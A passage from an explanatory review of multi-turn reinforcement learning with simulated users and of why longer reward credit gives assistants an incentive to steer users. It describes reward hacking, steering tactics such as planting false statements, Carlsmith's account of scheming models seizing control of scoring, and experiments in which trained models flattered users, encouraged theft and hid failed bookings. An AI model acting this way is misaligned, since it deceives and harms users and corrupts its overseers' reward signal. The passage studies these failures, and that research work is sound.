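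Paying people to write the user's messages during training would cost too much. Suh, Raj and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants*, generated about 100,000 conversations for each training run. People in their study took a median of 78 seconds to write a message, so writing five messages for each conversation would take nearly 11,000 hours. A user simulator, a language model that writes the user's side, produced the messages within a three-day run on eight processors.

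### How a simulated conversation runs

Suh and colleagues started from WildChat, a public collection of real conversations with ChatGPT. In most versions of their set-up, training repeats these steps:

1. A language model summarises what the user in a real conversation wanted. The summary is the "intent", and the assistant never sees it.
2. The real user's opening message starts a new conversation, and the assistant replies.
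3. The simulator reads the intent and the conversation so far, then writes the user's next message or ends the conversation.
4. The assistant and the simulator alternate for up to five exchanges, a limit that covers 91% of WildChat conversations.
5. Two judge models read the intent and the conversation, and each gives a score from 0 to 10. The average is the reward for the whole conversation.
6. GRPO compares five conversations with the same opening and reinforces every reply in those that scored above the group's average.

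In the multi-turn objective, the user's next message comes from the distribution P(xₜ₊₁ | sₜ, aₜ). A simulator replaces P with its own distribution, and training maximises expected reward under that distribution, even where it differs from how real users reply. Single-reply RLHF doesn't have this source of error because each episode ends after the model's reply.

The café example shows how such an error turns into a training error. At γ = 1, the immediate answer earned a return of 1.00 and the clarifying question earned 1.30, but the 1.30 assumes that the owner answers the question. Suppose some owners ignore it and repeat their request, and that the assistant's next reply then scores only 0.2. If a share p of owners answer, the question's return is

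0.4 + 0.9p + 0.2(1 − p) = 0.6 + 0.7p,

which beats 1.00 only when p is above about 0.57. If 40% of real owners would answer, the true return is 0.88, and guessing is better. A simulator that always answers would still put the return at 1.30, and training would make the question more likely.

Models instructed to play the user tend to be too helpful. *MIMESIS* (Phan, Huynh and colleagues, 2026) measured the effect on τ-bench, a test in which an agent serves a customer while using a company's software. An agent built on GPT-5.5 succeeded 63.6% of the time with real people as customers, and 82.4% to 84.4% of the time when three leading commercial models played the customer. With two small models that had no special training, its success rate was about 15 points lower than with real people. Simulators built for the purpose were off by at most 10.3 points.

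### Does a more realistic user produce a better assistant?

Suh and colleagues trained several copies of the same 3-billion-parameter assistant, changing only the simulator and keeping the judges, scoring rules and algorithm the same. All four simulators began as the same 14-billion-parameter model.

The simplest simulated user was a language model instructed to act like a human, start out vague and make occasional mistakes, and it wrote every user message itself. Another version took its opening message from a real user. A third was also given a random trait for each conversation, such as impatience or careless typing. For the fourth, Suh and colleagues fine-tuned the model on user messages from about 269,000 WildChat conversations, so it learned to predict what people write next and when they end the conversation.

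They then tested the assistants on WildBench, a set of 1,024 real tasks. The assistant writes one reply to an existing conversation, and a separate panel of judge models checks it against a list of about 11 requirements. The last column below gives the two training judges' scores, out of 100, for whole conversations with a simulator that none of the assistants had trained with. That simulator had learned from later WildChat users talking to other assistants.

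| Training user | WildBench wins against the starting model, % | Requirements met, % | Score with an unfamiliar simulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | – | 51.1 | 61.1 |
| Role-player | 55.4 | 53.6 | 73.0 |
| Role-player, real opening message | 59.9 | 56.6 | 74.7 |
| Role-player, real opening and varied manner | 61.3 | 57.7 | 76.8 |
| Fine-tuned on real users | 68.4 | 61.5 | 82.8 |
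| None: single replies to real transcripts | 67.9 | 61.0 | 80.9 |

Making the simulated user more realistic improved the assistant at each step. The fine-tuned simulator's advantage over the plain role-player was largest in creative writing, where the assistant trained with it met 12.9 percentage points more of the requirements. The two assistants did not differ detectably in maths and coding, where success depends less on understanding the user.

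Suh and colleagues also recruited 283 paid participants through Prolific to write a blog post, a creative piece or a personal statement. At each turn, participants chose between replies from two unnamed assistants shown side by side, and the conversation continued from the chosen reply. Conversations lasted at least five turns. The assistant trained with the plain role-player won 50.6% of choices against the starting model (95% interval 46.5% to 54.9%), so its training had no detectable benefit. The assistant trained with the fine-tuned simulator won 58.1% against the starting model and 57.3% against the role-player's assistant.

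Training with the role-player raised the assistant's score against that role-player from 68.5 to 88.5 out of 100. The same assistant scored 72.9 against the fine-tuned simulator, while the assistant trained with that simulator scored 82.5. The assistant trained with the role-player had learned to do well with one unusually easy user, who did not behave like people do.

The human study tested only the role-player with the simplest prompt. Versions with better prompts did better on WildBench, so the gap of 7 to 8 points probably overstates what fine-tuning adds over a careful prompt. The two assistants also shared one transcript, because each turn continued from whichever reply the person chose. The percentages therefore measure which next reply people preferred, and are weaker evidence of how a whole conversation with one assistant would have gone.

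A larger role-player did not help. Suh and colleagues gave the role-player with varied manners a newer underlying model, first at 14 billion parameters and then at 32 billion. Assistants trained against it won 60.0% and 63.3% of comparisons with the starting model, within the margin of error of the earlier 61.3%. Fine-tuned simulators did improve with size. Assistants trained against simulators of 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters won 67.9%, 68.4% and 75.0%. Suh and colleagues suggest that a stronger role-player writes more fluent messages but not more typical ones, whereas a larger fine-tuned model predicts real users better.

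Phan and colleagues reached a similar result with agents that use tools. They trained a 9-billion-parameter simulator, MIMESIS, on human conversations and on people's own accounts of why they sent each message. They then used reinforcement learning to make it act out 13 awkward behaviours of real users, such as hiding the standard they will judge an answer by, gradually changing what they want, or not cooperating with clarifying questions. Agents trained with MIMESIS averaged 29.5 across eight test environments, against 26.1 for agents trained with GPT-5.5 as the user. They led by 1.5 to 4.6 points with each of the nine simulators used for testing, none of which had been used in training. This supports transfer between simulators, but all nine were language models, so it doesn't show how the agents would do with people.

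Training against a role-playing model can still help real users. In *COLLABLLM*, Wu, Galley and colleagues (2025) trained an 8-billion-parameter model with GPT-4o-mini playing the user, then had 201 people write documents with one of three assistants over at least eight turns. Compared with the starting model, the trained model raised satisfaction by 17.6% and reduced the time people spent by 10.4%. Suh and colleagues borrowed their role-playing prompt from this work but found no benefit with people. The rewards may explain the difference. Wu and colleagues' reward partly measured how close the final result came to a reference answer, which an easy simulated user can't inflate as readily as a judge's opinion of the conversation.

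### Compared with single replies to real transcripts

The last row of the table shows the early RLHF set-up. For each assistant reply in the real transcripts, Suh and colleagues had the model write its own version and scored it, using the same judges, scoring rules and algorithm as in the multi-turn runs.

On WildBench, the single-reply assistant won 63.0%, 57.3% and 57.9% of comparisons against the three assistants trained with role-players. Multi-turn training with an unrealistic user was therefore worse than training without a simulated user. The single-reply assistant tied with the assistant trained with the fine-tuned simulator, winning 49.3% of comparisons (±2.8 points).

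In whole conversations with each of five simulators, the assistant trained with the fine-tuned simulator scored 0.9 to 2.2 points out of 100 higher than the single-reply assistant. The best assistant trained with a role-player scored higher than the single-reply assistant with two simulators and lower with three, by as much as 4.1 points.

Each test favours one kind of training. WildBench scores one reply to a fixed transcript, which is what the single-reply assistant was trained to produce, and it can't reward a question that only helps two turns later. The simulated conversations resemble the multi-turn assistants' training, and one of the five test simulators was also used to train them. No human raters compared the two kinds of training directly. On this evidence, crediting replies for their effect on later turns adds at most a couple of points, and only when the simulated user is realistic.

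This also affects how to interpret earlier gains. Gao and colleagues found that REFUEL beat single-reply training by about five points, but a model simulated the user in both training and testing. Suh and colleagues list REFUEL and MTPO among the many studies that tested an assistant with the same simulated user it had trained with, and their own results show how much such tests can overstate an assistant's performance.

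Wu and colleagues offer more direct evidence that later turns matter. To score a reply, they simulate up to w further turns, calculate a reward for the resulting conversation, and average over several such continuations. The reward is

task score − length penalty + interactivity score,

where the length penalty grows with the amount of text and stops at 1, and a judge model gives the interactivity score between 0 and 1. Ordinary PPO or DPO then trains on single replies with this score. The simulated turns only help to score the reply, as they did for Zhang, Knox and Choi's clarifying questions.

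In one example, a user asks for a function that splits a text file into words. The starting model also converted everything to lower case and deleted common words, unasked. The trained model asked about such choices before writing any code. A judge scoring immediate helpfulness preferred the starting model's guess, so training on its scores would have reinforced guessing. With w at 2 or 3, the question scored much higher. On document editing, scoring with one to three simulated turns also gave better results than applying the same reward to the immediate reply.

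The headline improvement of 18.5% is an average of relative gains, and the absolute gains are smaller. Compared with the same model prompted to ask questions, the trained model raised the similarity of its documents to the original articles from 35.0 to 36.8, the share of working programs from 11% to 13%, and the share of correct maths answers from 12.5% to 16.5%. It also asked unnecessary questions. On a separate test, it asked for clarification on 53% of ambiguous questions, up from 16%, but also on 28% of clear ones, up from 10%.

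### A scripted user

A developer can avoid simulator errors by scripting the user's turns. Li and colleagues developed a curriculum method to reduce the accuracy that models lose when a task arrives in pieces. They split maths and coding problems into up to five parts and revealed one per turn, regardless of what the model wrote. A wrong guess can therefore mislead the model later, but it doesn't change what the user writes.

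In long conversations, a model at first almost never reaches the right answer, so GRPO has nothing to reinforce. Li and colleagues therefore began with complete problems and recorded the average reward. They then moved to problems split into two parts, and added a part each time the average reward reached 80% of the average for complete problems.

In 10% of the multi-turn conversations, the script withheld some of the parts, and the model earned its reward by writing "Abstain" instead of guessing.

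After training, Qwen3-8B's accuracy on tasks split across several messages rose from 62.6% to 75.1% of its accuracy when the same pieces came in a single message, averaged over four kinds of task. The model also recognised 73.4% of the problems that were not yet solvable, up from 33.5%. It improved on database queries and calls to software tools too, although training had included neither.

Tests on a smaller model, with 1.7 billion parameters, show how much depends on the settings. The percentages have the same meaning as above.

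| Training | Accuracy kept when the task comes in pieces, % | Unsolvable problems recognised, % |
|---|---|---|
| None | 58.8 | 23.0 |
| No reward for abstaining | 64.3 | 17.4 |
| No curriculum | 63.2 | 57.8 |
| Full method, 10% unsolvable | 71.9 | 68.4 |
| 50% unsolvable | 27.4 | 92.8 |

Without the reward for abstaining, the model became more willing to guess than before training. When half the conversations were unsolvable, it abstained so often that it stopped solving problems.

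Abstaining does not hurt the model's performance in this environment, because the script supplies the next part anyway. The model learns to wait and has no incentive to learn which question would get the missing fact. With a real user, a reply that only declines to answer could end the conversation.

### The user's reaction as a reward

A simulator can supply rewards as well as messages. Naous, Boutilier and colleagues (2026), in *Training User Simulators with Latent Intrinsic Feedback*, trained simulators to write a hidden assessment, including a rating of the assistant from 1 to 5, before each message. The assessment is hidden because users seldom state theirs. Naous and colleagues used Gemini 3.1 Pro to label WildChat messages and found criticism in 14% and praise in about 1%.

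Gemini also wrote the assessments that the simulators learned from, so those assessments are a model's guesses at what users thought. On 909 conversations that people had rated, a 4-billion-parameter simulator's ratings correlated at 0.38 with the human ratings, compared with 0.24 for an ordinary model of the same size prompted to play the user.

Naous and colleagues then trained a 1.5-billion-parameter assistant in conversation with these simulators. Before training, it met 28.8% of WildBench's requirements. Training raised this to 39.8% with a prompted role-player and a separate judge, 41.1% with the new simulator and a separate judge, and 41.4% with the new simulator's own ratings as the reward, which used less than half the computation. Repeated runs of the same assistant varied by up to one percentage point, so the clear gain is the reduction in computation. Simulator realism mattered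 less here than for Suh and colleagues, perhaps because both the assistant and the simulator were smaller.

Replacing the judge means one model supplies both the user's behaviour and the reward, so a mistaken view of what users like affects both. *Towards Better Agents for Multi-Turn User Interaction* (Zhao, Wen and colleagues, 2026) keeps an independent check when training customer-service agents. A program inspects the final state of the company's records to decide whether an attempt succeeded, and the method adds credit from the customer's next message to that outcome.

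The simulator labels each of its messages with what the customer is doing, and the agent never sees the label. Confirming, finishing or giving information that the agent asked for counts as +1. Asking what the agent means, challenging its solution or changing the request counts as −1, and a vague message counts as 0. The score goes to everything the agent did since the customer's previous message, and training compares it with the scores at the same point in other attempts at the task. The agent's advantage is

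outcome advantage + 0.5 × reaction advantage.

Suppose four attempts all fail, so the outcome advantage is zero for each. After the agent's second stretch of work, three customers supply what it asked for and one asks what it meant, so the reaction scores are +1, +1, +1 and −1. After the usual rescaling and the factor of 0.5, the clear requests get +0.29 and the confusing one gets −0.87. In Zhao and colleagues' runs, between 31% and 39% of groups had all succeeded or all failed, so outcome advantages of zero are common.

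Compared with training on the outcome alone, average success over nine test domains rose from 34.7% to 40.6% for an 8-billion-parameter model and from 42.5% to 52.7% for a 14-billion-parameter model. Nearly all of the larger model's gain came from two telephone-support domains, where success rose from 26.3% to 83.6% and from 50.6% to 82.7%. In those tasks, customers carry out steps on their own phones and report what happened, so their next message often shows whether the agent's instruction worked, whereas an airline customer usually can't see whether the agent changed the right record. On one of the retail tests, both models scored about 7 or 8 points lower than with outcome rewards alone.

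In single runs with altered labels, both the content and the timing of the reactions mattered. The 8-billion-parameter model averaged 39.4% with correctly matched reactions and 34.7% with none. It averaged 33.9% when Zhao and colleagues assigned each reaction to the wrong stretch of work, 32.7% when they randomised the labels, and 15.1% when they reversed the sign of the reaction credit.

Phan and colleagues also used the simulator's hidden thoughts, but as a source of advice. After a conversation, another model reads the simulator's thought and next message and writes a short note on how the agent's reply could have been better. Training then gives more weight to the words in the original reply that the agent would have been more likely to produce if it had seen the note. This raised the average score with the nine test simulators from 29.5 to 31.1.

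### What the scores would miss

These studies measured people's preferences and satisfaction, judges' scores and completed tasks, but not whether the assistant changed what the user wanted. A user whose goal changed, like the café owner who ends up with a list instead of a formula, may still be pleased with the result and say so.

The rewards differ in how much of this they could detect. Suh and colleagues' judges are given the user's original intent, so they could notice that the owner never got the formula. Zhao and colleagues' check of the company's records does not depend on the customer's mood. The ratings from Naous and colleagues' simulators are more vulnerable because they are designed to cover only what a user could notice. A false claim that the user can't check would not lower the rating, as with the 8K televisions in the simulated shop.

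The reaction labels also penalise an agent whenever a customer challenges it, even if the agent was right to refuse a request. During one of Zhao and colleagues' runs, favourable reactions rose from 70% to 83% of messages. Either better service or learning to get customers to agree could explain the rise. Zhao and colleagues kept the weight on reactions at 0.5 to limit reward hacking, but acknowledge that this does not remove the risk.

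As training changes the assistant, it can steer conversations into situations that the user simulator's training data never covered. Suh and colleagues warn that the simulator's messages may become unrealistic there, and that the assistant can then earn rewards by exploiting the errors. They suggest starting each simulation from a real, partly finished conversation and running it for only a turn or two. That leaves less room for errors to build up, but it also shortens the credit horizon, so the assistant might not learn to ask questions that only help later in the conversation. Retraining the simulator on new conversations between people and the latest assistant would avoid that trade-off, but it would use up the human time that simulation was meant to save.

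Suh and Phan and their colleagues tested an assistant with a simulator it had not trained with, which exposes tricks that work on only one simulated user. A way of steering users that also works on people would pass this test, and could even raise the assistant's win rate in a human study.

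## Why longer credit creates an incentive to steer

A more realistic simulated user would not remove the incentive to steer, because steering works on real people too. The incentive comes from the way training assigns credit, and the argument for it has five premises:

1. Later rewards depend on the state of the conversation.
2. Earlier replies change that state.
3. Training credits earlier replies with later rewards.
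4. During training, the model sometimes writes replies that shift the state towards easier rewards.
5. The scores for those replies don't penalise the shift enough to cancel the gain.

If all five hold, training makes steering more likely. "Enough" has an exact meaning here. Compared with an honest reply in the same state, training favours the steering reply when

γ × (gain in the return from the next turn onwards) > loss in this turn's score.

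In the café example, talking the owner out of the formula lowered the reward by 0.04 in the first turn and raised it by 0.05 in the second, so it increased the total discounted reward when γ was above 0.8.

### Testing the premises

In a conversation with a person, later rewards nearly always depend on the state, since a patient user with a simple question is easier to satisfy than an angry one with a hard question. In the programming tasks that Chen and colleagues used, however, no reply could make the hidden tests easier, so the model had nothing to gain by steering. Developers can bring other tasks closer to this by rewarding a result that the user's mood can't affect. The main reward for Zhao and colleagues' customer-service agents depended on the state of the company's records, and a refund doesn't appear there just because the customer stops asking for it.

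Earlier replies change the state because most conversations are meant to inform the user. Developers can avoid this effect on the user only by scripting the user's messages, as Li and colleagues did. Simulated users may be easier to influence than people in some ways. *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models* (2025) cites research in which persuasion over several turns changed language models' stances. A model that plays the user or judges the transcript could be persuaded in the same way.

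Developers choose how to assign credit to each turn. *UserRL* (2025) describes crediting each turn with its discounted future rewards as "rewarding early enabling moves". This method credits a clarifying question that leads to higher rewards later, but it equally credits a reply that raises later rewards by making the user less demanding.

Setting γ to 0 removes this incentive, but it also removes the credit a clarifying question receives from later turns. Farquhar and colleagues prove in *MONA* that a model trained this way has no incentive to control later states or rewards, while ordinary reinforcement learning gives it an incentive to control all of them.

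A more selective approach keeps some later credit and blocks the rest. In *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022) start from the fact that a system has an incentive to control part of the state only if a causal path runs from its action, through that part, to the reward. They call part of the state "delicate" if it is hard to say what value it should have and easy to do harm by changing it on purpose, as with a person's political beliefs. Their method calculates later rewards as if the delicate part had developed as it would have after some default action.

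In the café example, training would score the second turn as if the owner still wanted the formula. The clarifying question would still get credit for later rewards that come from the facts it brings out, but talking the owner out of the request would earn nothing extra. However, someone would have to separate the delicate parts of a conversation from the rest, and one sentence can change both what a user knows and what they want. Beyond a single step, experiments also can't measure these effects separately, so the method needs a trustworthy causal model of the user. Even then, the language model might change the user's beliefs as a side effect.

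A model also has to try steering before training can reinforce it. Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift*, call an incentive "present" if a behaviour would raise performance, "revealed" if a learner with enough capacity and training would learn that behaviour, and "pursued" if the learner actually does it. A present incentive may never lead to steering, because the gain may be too small to stand out from the noise. But developers can't rely on the model never trying it. If a model steers in one reply per thousand prompts, a run of 256,000 episodes, the length of InstructGPT's, would contain about 256 steering replies.

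Longer episodes also widen the range of strategies that training can find. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) point out in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* that a model can't carry out a form of influence that takes ten steps if the episode has only five.

The last way to stop steering is for the judge to penalize it, but the penalty needed grows with the number of turns remaining. If a reply raises the reward on each later turn by 0.05, a deduction of 0.06 is enough when one turn remains. When ten turns remain, the gain is 0.5 at γ = 1 and about 0.29 at γ = 0.9. A judge that deducts the same small amount for an evasive reply at any point will therefore stop steering near the end of a conversation but not near the beginning.

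### Influence on the verdict and influence on the next turn

One objection is that single-reply training already rewards influence. Carroll and colleagues accept this, noting that ordinary RLHF can push a model to win over annotators by flattering them, sounding authoritative or leaving out information. Multi-turn training can produce the same tricks as single-reply training. In *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (2026), a model that wrote up to four replies to a simulated patient exploited the reward model with habits that had also appeared in single-reply training, such as asking several questions at once and offering the patient a set of options.

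But these tricks raise the score of the reply that contains them, while steering raises the scores of later replies. We can separate the two by checking whether training still favors one reply over another when both have the same immediate score. In the business-plan example, only multi-turn training did.

The two kinds of influence can also affect different people. If paid annotators score the transcripts, flattery influences the annotator, while changing the subject influences the user. If users rate replies themselves, a user who feels grateful after the first reply may also rate the second more generously. The false claim that a television had 8K resolution could both raise the current rating and give the customer no reason to ask about resolution later.

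Credit from later turns can also discourage some kinds of influence. Carroll and colleagues give the example of a recommender system that offers clickbait, which raises engagement briefly but then makes users lose trust in the recommendations. A system that optimises only the next click always chooses clickbait, while one with a longer horizon avoids it. YouTube explored longer horizons partly for this reason. Longer credit therefore encourages influence that raises later reward. It discourages harmful influence only if the harm lowers later reward, which doesn't happen when a café owner never discovers that the formula was possible.

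### Forms of steering

Which kind of steering pays depends on the scoring rule. The examples in this table are invented.

| Form | Example | When it pays |
|---|---|---|
| Lowering expectations | Warns that any formula will be rough, so that an ordinary one pleases the owner | The reward is the user's satisfaction |
| Diverting from a hard request | Suggests writing a slogan before looking at costs | The judge scores each reply against the latest message |
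| Drawing out praise | Asks for feedback right after an easy success | The user's reactions count as reward |
| Prolonging the exchange | Gives half the answer and offers the rest | Every turn adds a positive score |
| Ending the exchange | Says that the problem is solved | Further turns would probably lower the total or the average |
| Planting text | Writes "as you confirmed, all staff have the same contract" | The judge checks later replies against the transcript |

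Planting text works because the transcript is part of the state. If the owner doesn't notice the false statement about contracts, the model can build a formula on it, and a judge who has only the transcript will find the formula consistent with it. A model that keeps notes between conversations could carry the false statement into the next one.

Training can easily change the length of an exchange, but the results are hard to predict. *FrameThinker* (2025) describes an experiment that rewarded a video-analysis model for taking more turns. The average number of turns rose to more than three, then collapsed around training step 270, when the model stopped reasoning and gave a random answer on its next turn. The task involved no user, so this wasn't steering, but it shows that a reward for length can destroy the work it was meant to encourage.

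### Hard cases

Good teaching, medicine and sales often make later rewards easier to get too, so they differ from steering only in whether they serve the user's goal.

Suppose a tutor gives a student easier exercises after three failures. A reward based on correct answers goes up because the student gets more of them right. If the student was missing an intermediate step and later returns to the hard exercises, the tutor has taught well. If the student has an exam at the original level and never returns to that level, the tutor has steered. The tutor's message could be identical in both cases, and the share of correct answers would not distinguish them, but a test at the original level would.

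A doctor who calms a frightened patient also makes the rest of the appointment easier. This helps the patient if the fear is out of proportion, or if it stops them from understanding their options. Calming them doesn't help if they become too relaxed to mention a worrying symptom, although they may leave more satisfied.

A salesperson's job is to change what the customer wants, which makes the definition harder to apply. Telling a customer about a real feature they need serves their goal, but inventing a deadline does not. Jiang and colleagues' messaging system earned its reward when the customer bought something, so it had an incentive to steer whenever a sale was bad for the customer. But someone who is only browsing may have no goal until the salesperson suggests a new kitchen. Whether the salesperson served the customer's goal then depends on whether we consider their goal before or after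 the conversation.

Forbidding all changes to what users want would rule out too much. Krueger and colleagues distinguish removing a system's incentive to change people's preferences from rewarding it for keeping those preferences the same. They often prefer removing the incentive, because that still allows people to change their minds when they hear a good argument.

### Why "what the user wants" is a moving standard

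Carroll and colleagues describe Alice, who has health problems and asks an AI assistant to refuse any later request for unhealthy food. Training rewards the assistant for her future satisfaction, and soothing her worries satisfies her more than reminding her about her diet. She ends up eating badly and is truly satisfied, though this outcome would have horrified her when she made the request.

They formalise this by replacing the single reward function R with a family of them, R_θ. Here θ is the person's "cognitive state", which covers anything that affects how they judge an action, including preferences, beliefs and emotions. In an ordinary decision process, an action changes the state s. In theirs, it can change θ as well:

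next s and next θ ~ T(· | s, θ, action).

The same person can then give the same reply different scores at different times, and the system's actions help decide which score it gets.

In one of their examples, a system can show conspiracy theories to a man named Bob. He hates the first one and rates it −100, but it turns him into a conspiracy theorist who rates each later one +100. The total is positive by the third. A system that maximises the sum of the ratings Bob gives at each step will therefore convert him whenever it has more than two steps.

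Another example shows that a system can gain by influencing someone even when every version of that person objects to the influence. The numbers are the person's ratings of the system's two possible actions.

| Person's state | System leaves them alone | System influences them |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 5 | 0 |
| Influenced | 25 | 20 |

In either state, the person would rather the system left them alone. Over three turns, leaving them alone earns 5 + 5 + 5 = 15. Influencing them twice and then stopping earns 0 + 20 + 25 = 45, because the influenced person rates everything higher. An assistant that lowers a user's expectations would benefit in the same way.

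Carroll and colleagues compare eight answers to the question of whose ratings should count, and find a weakness in each.

| Ratings that count | Weakness |
|---|---|
| The person's at each step | Pays for converting Bob |
| The person's at the end | Ignores all earlier objections |
| The person's at the start | Can lock in early views, or lead the person somewhere they will hate |
| Those they would have given without the system | Gives up on improving their judgement, and can still reward influence |
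| The person's at each step, with a ban on altering how their preferences develop | Often leaves the system almost nothing to do |
| The person's at the next step only | Can still reward clickbait, and limits what the system can do |
| Those of one "correct" version of the person | Someone has to choose that version |
| All versions must rate the system at least as highly as inaction | Often only inaction qualifies |

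Relying on a person's starting preferences can lead to bad outcomes. Carroll and colleagues give the example of Derek, who dreams of being a poet but would hate the life once he had it. A system that follows his starting preferences would encourage him. Their second example is a therapy chatbot that learns a user's preferences while the user still endorses unhealthy thoughts. The chatbot could keep encouraging those thoughts, even if the user would otherwise have come to question them.

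Developers make this choice when they decide how to collect rewards for multi-turn training. Under some simplifying assumptions, asking the user to rate each reply corresponds to the first row of the table, and asking for one rating at the end of the conversation corresponds to the second. Scoring a whole conversation with a reward model built from the user's initial preferences corresponds to the third.

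The definition of steering has the same problem because it refers to the user's goal. It works best when the user would have the same goal before and after the conversation, as with the café owner, who would presumably welcome a correct formula at either point. It works less well for tutors and therapists, whose job is partly to change what people think and want.

### The incentivized episode

The length of the episode determines how far ahead training can reward steering, but developers may be wrong about that length. In *Scheming AIs*, a report on whether AI systems might fake good behaviour during training to gain power, Joe Carlsmith distinguishes two meanings of "episode". The "intuitive episode" is whatever natural unit the developers choose, such as one chat. The "incentivized episode" is the period after an action over which training directly punishes the model for ignoring consequences.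 It can't extend past the end of training, because no update can depend on what happens afterwards.

Carlsmith illustrates the gap with an agent that chooses each day between one point for itself and ten points for the next day's agent. If each day is an episode, the agent should take the single point. Krueger and colleagues set γ to 0 and tested agents on a similar game, a prisoner's dilemma that each agent plays against its own past choices. Simple policy-gradient learners took the immediate reward, as intended. But some agents trained with Q-learning, which estimates the value of each action, learned to cooperate with their future selves almost 90% of the time.

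Selection between models can also lengthen the incentivized episode. Krueger and colleagues trained several learners and regularly replaced the worst with copies of the best. This "population-based training" can favour a learner whose earlier actions improve its later score, even if each learner optimises only its immediate reward. Moving the learners between copies of the environment, so that none stayed to benefit from its earlier actions, fixed the problem in two simple tests but did not work well in a simulated recommender system. Carlsmith thinks this kind of selection may exert much weaker pressure than the training updates.

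The reward can also include later consequences. Carroll and colleagues consider a recommender that always picks the video with the highest predicted viewing time for the whole session, and whose developers keep retraining the predictor on new sessions. Although each choice looks like a single step, they show that the system ends up behaving the same way as long-horizon reinforcement learning if the predictions are accurate enough. Jiang and colleagues' method has the same structure. It trains one reply at a time on predicted sales, but its incentivized episode covers the whole logged conversation.

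### How much steering within an episode matters

Some researchers think it is tolerable for a model to optimise within a single episode, because a model that cares only about its score for the current conversation has no reason to plan beyond it. They accept that RLHF can reward a model for manipulating its judges, but they worry much more about a model that behaves well during training so that it can later pursue a far longer-term goal.

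Some researchers propose having an overseer approve single steps, because rewards for outcomes encourage instrumental behaviour, which is behaviour that helps with almost any goal, such as gaining influence over the person who gives the scores. If an outcome reward contains a small mistake, the model can gain from any plan that exploits it, however long, whereas a similar mistake in an approval score usually reinforces only the step that the overseer misjudged.

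Critics of step-by-step approval reply that the short horizon does less than it seems to. For any approval score M, there is a reward that leads to the same best behaviour with full credit for later turns:

reward = M(this reply) − γ × M(best next reply).

In the tap example, the plumber gave the clarifying question 0.8 and the list 0.4. If the best second reply would get 0.9 after either of them, the conversation then ends, and γ is 1, the formula subtracts 0.9 from each score, so the first replies get rewards of −0.1 and −0.5. The second turn adds 0.9 to each, so the returns are 0.8 and 0.4 again. If the list had led to an easier second turn, where the best reply would get 0.95, the formula would have subtracted 0.95 and the second turn would have added it back, leaving the list's return at 0.4. The subtraction removes any gain from making the next turn easier, as setting γ to 0 also does.

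The critics also doubt that approval prevents manipulation. To train a capable model, an overseer has to predict where each step will lead. This may include imagining the model's later arguments in detail, and those arguments could persuade the overseer. Supporters of approval answer that the overseer only needs to reject a manipulative step when it appears, and that AI assistance could keep the overseer more capable than the model. Farquhar and colleagues add in *MONA* that approval must not depend on observed outcomes, because otherwise the incentive for multi-step reward hacking returns.

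Carlsmith's account suggests that the first position becomes harder to hold as episodes get longer. If an episode lasted a month, a model whose only goal is a high score would have a reason to help seize control of the scoring process if doing so would raise its score within the month. Carlsmith notes that training would still not directly push the model toward goals about the distant future, since no update can depend on events trillions of years away. But a model practiced at reasoning about consequences a month ahead may be more likely to develop goals that reach beyond the episode. Carlsmith calls part of this argument a hazy intuition.

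Carlsmith says that approving short steps for their long-term value has a similar risk, because it also directs the model's reasoning towards the distant future. An overseer might judge that a plan will make a company successful in three years without being able to tell whether it will harm other people. Training would then give the same reward to a model that wants the company to succeed without harming others and to one that doesn't care about the harm.

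## Experiments and deployments: do trained models steer users?

Crediting earlier replies with later rewards gives a model an incentive to steer users, but the model may not learn to do so. There is good evidence that training on users' ratings can teach a model to manipulate those users. The evidence that manipulation increases with the credit horizon is much weaker, and some of it suggests the opposite.

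### Training on simulated thumbs-up

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small chat model from Meta, on the ratings of simulated users. Each round of training had four steps:

1. Another language model plays the users, and the current model replies to them.
2. A model rates every reply from 1 to 10 from the user's point of view.
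3. The researchers average the ratings within each conversation, then label the best-rated sixteenth of conversations "thumbs up" and the worst-rated sixteenth "thumbs down".
4. Training makes the replies in thumbs-up conversations more likely and those in thumbs-down conversations less likely.

The training method, Kahneman-Tversky optimisation, learns from separate good and bad examples instead of the matched pairs that DPO uses, so it suits the feedback companies collect from ordinary users. Every reply in a conversation gets the same label, so a high rating for the second of two replies helps reinforce the first.

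| Environment | Replies | What the user brings | What the model learned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Therapy talk | 1 | A harmful habit, such as gambling or theft, that they want to continue | To encourage the habit |
| Political questions | 1 | A political opinion | To agree, however extreme the opinion |
| Booking assistance | 2 | A request for a flight, room, table or ticket, which the booking tool always fails to book | To hide the failure |
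| Action advice | 2 | Doubts about whether to try something harmful | To play down the dangers |

The model had already undergone safety training, and at the start it gave few harmful replies outside the advice task. Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds and became more extreme as training went on. In one conversation, a pharmacist with a lottery habit wondered about taking medicine from work and selling it. The trained model called the plan clever and told her to watch the stock levels so that nobody would notice. Williams and colleagues found the same pattern in Google's Gemma 2 models, which have up to 27 billion parameters.

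Therapy talk and political questions involve no steering in the sense used here, because each conversation has only one reply and so no later reward that the model could make easier to get. The model flatters the person who is about to rate it.

The advice task is a much better match. A user might ask whether online bingo is a safe way to relax. GPT-4o-mini estimates how likely the user is to go ahead after reading the reply, and the program draws the outcome at random from that estimate. Users who go ahead have a good time and tend to rate the rest of the conversation more highly. Leaving the risks out of the first reply therefore raises the rating of the second. Williams and colleagues wrote this link into the simulation and call it unrealistic. The task shows that a model will learn to use such a link in training if it exists, but not how often one would occur with real users.

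### When a filter blocks the lie

In the booking task, the user can't see the assistant's calls to the booking tool or the error that comes back. Users tended to give poor ratings when the assistant admitted the error, so the model learned to avoid admitting it. It sometimes claimed that the booking had gone through, questioned whether the user should book at all, or kept asking for details as if it hadn't yet tried to book.

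Williams and colleagues then used GPT-4o-mini to filter harmful conversations out of the training data. The model stopped lying about bookings and instead learned to talk users out of them, for example by asking whether they really wanted to visit New York in such weather. A user given a false confirmation would probably find out eventually, but someone who has decided to stay at home may never learn that the booking system was down.

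The filter model could see the tool calls, and its instructions listed hiding an error as an example of deception, but it still let many of the nudges through. A check of the booking records, like the one Zhao and colleagues used for customer-service agents, would have given the lie, the nudge and the honest admission the same score, because none of them produced a booking. That would have removed the advantage of deceiving the user, but it would not have rewarded honesty.

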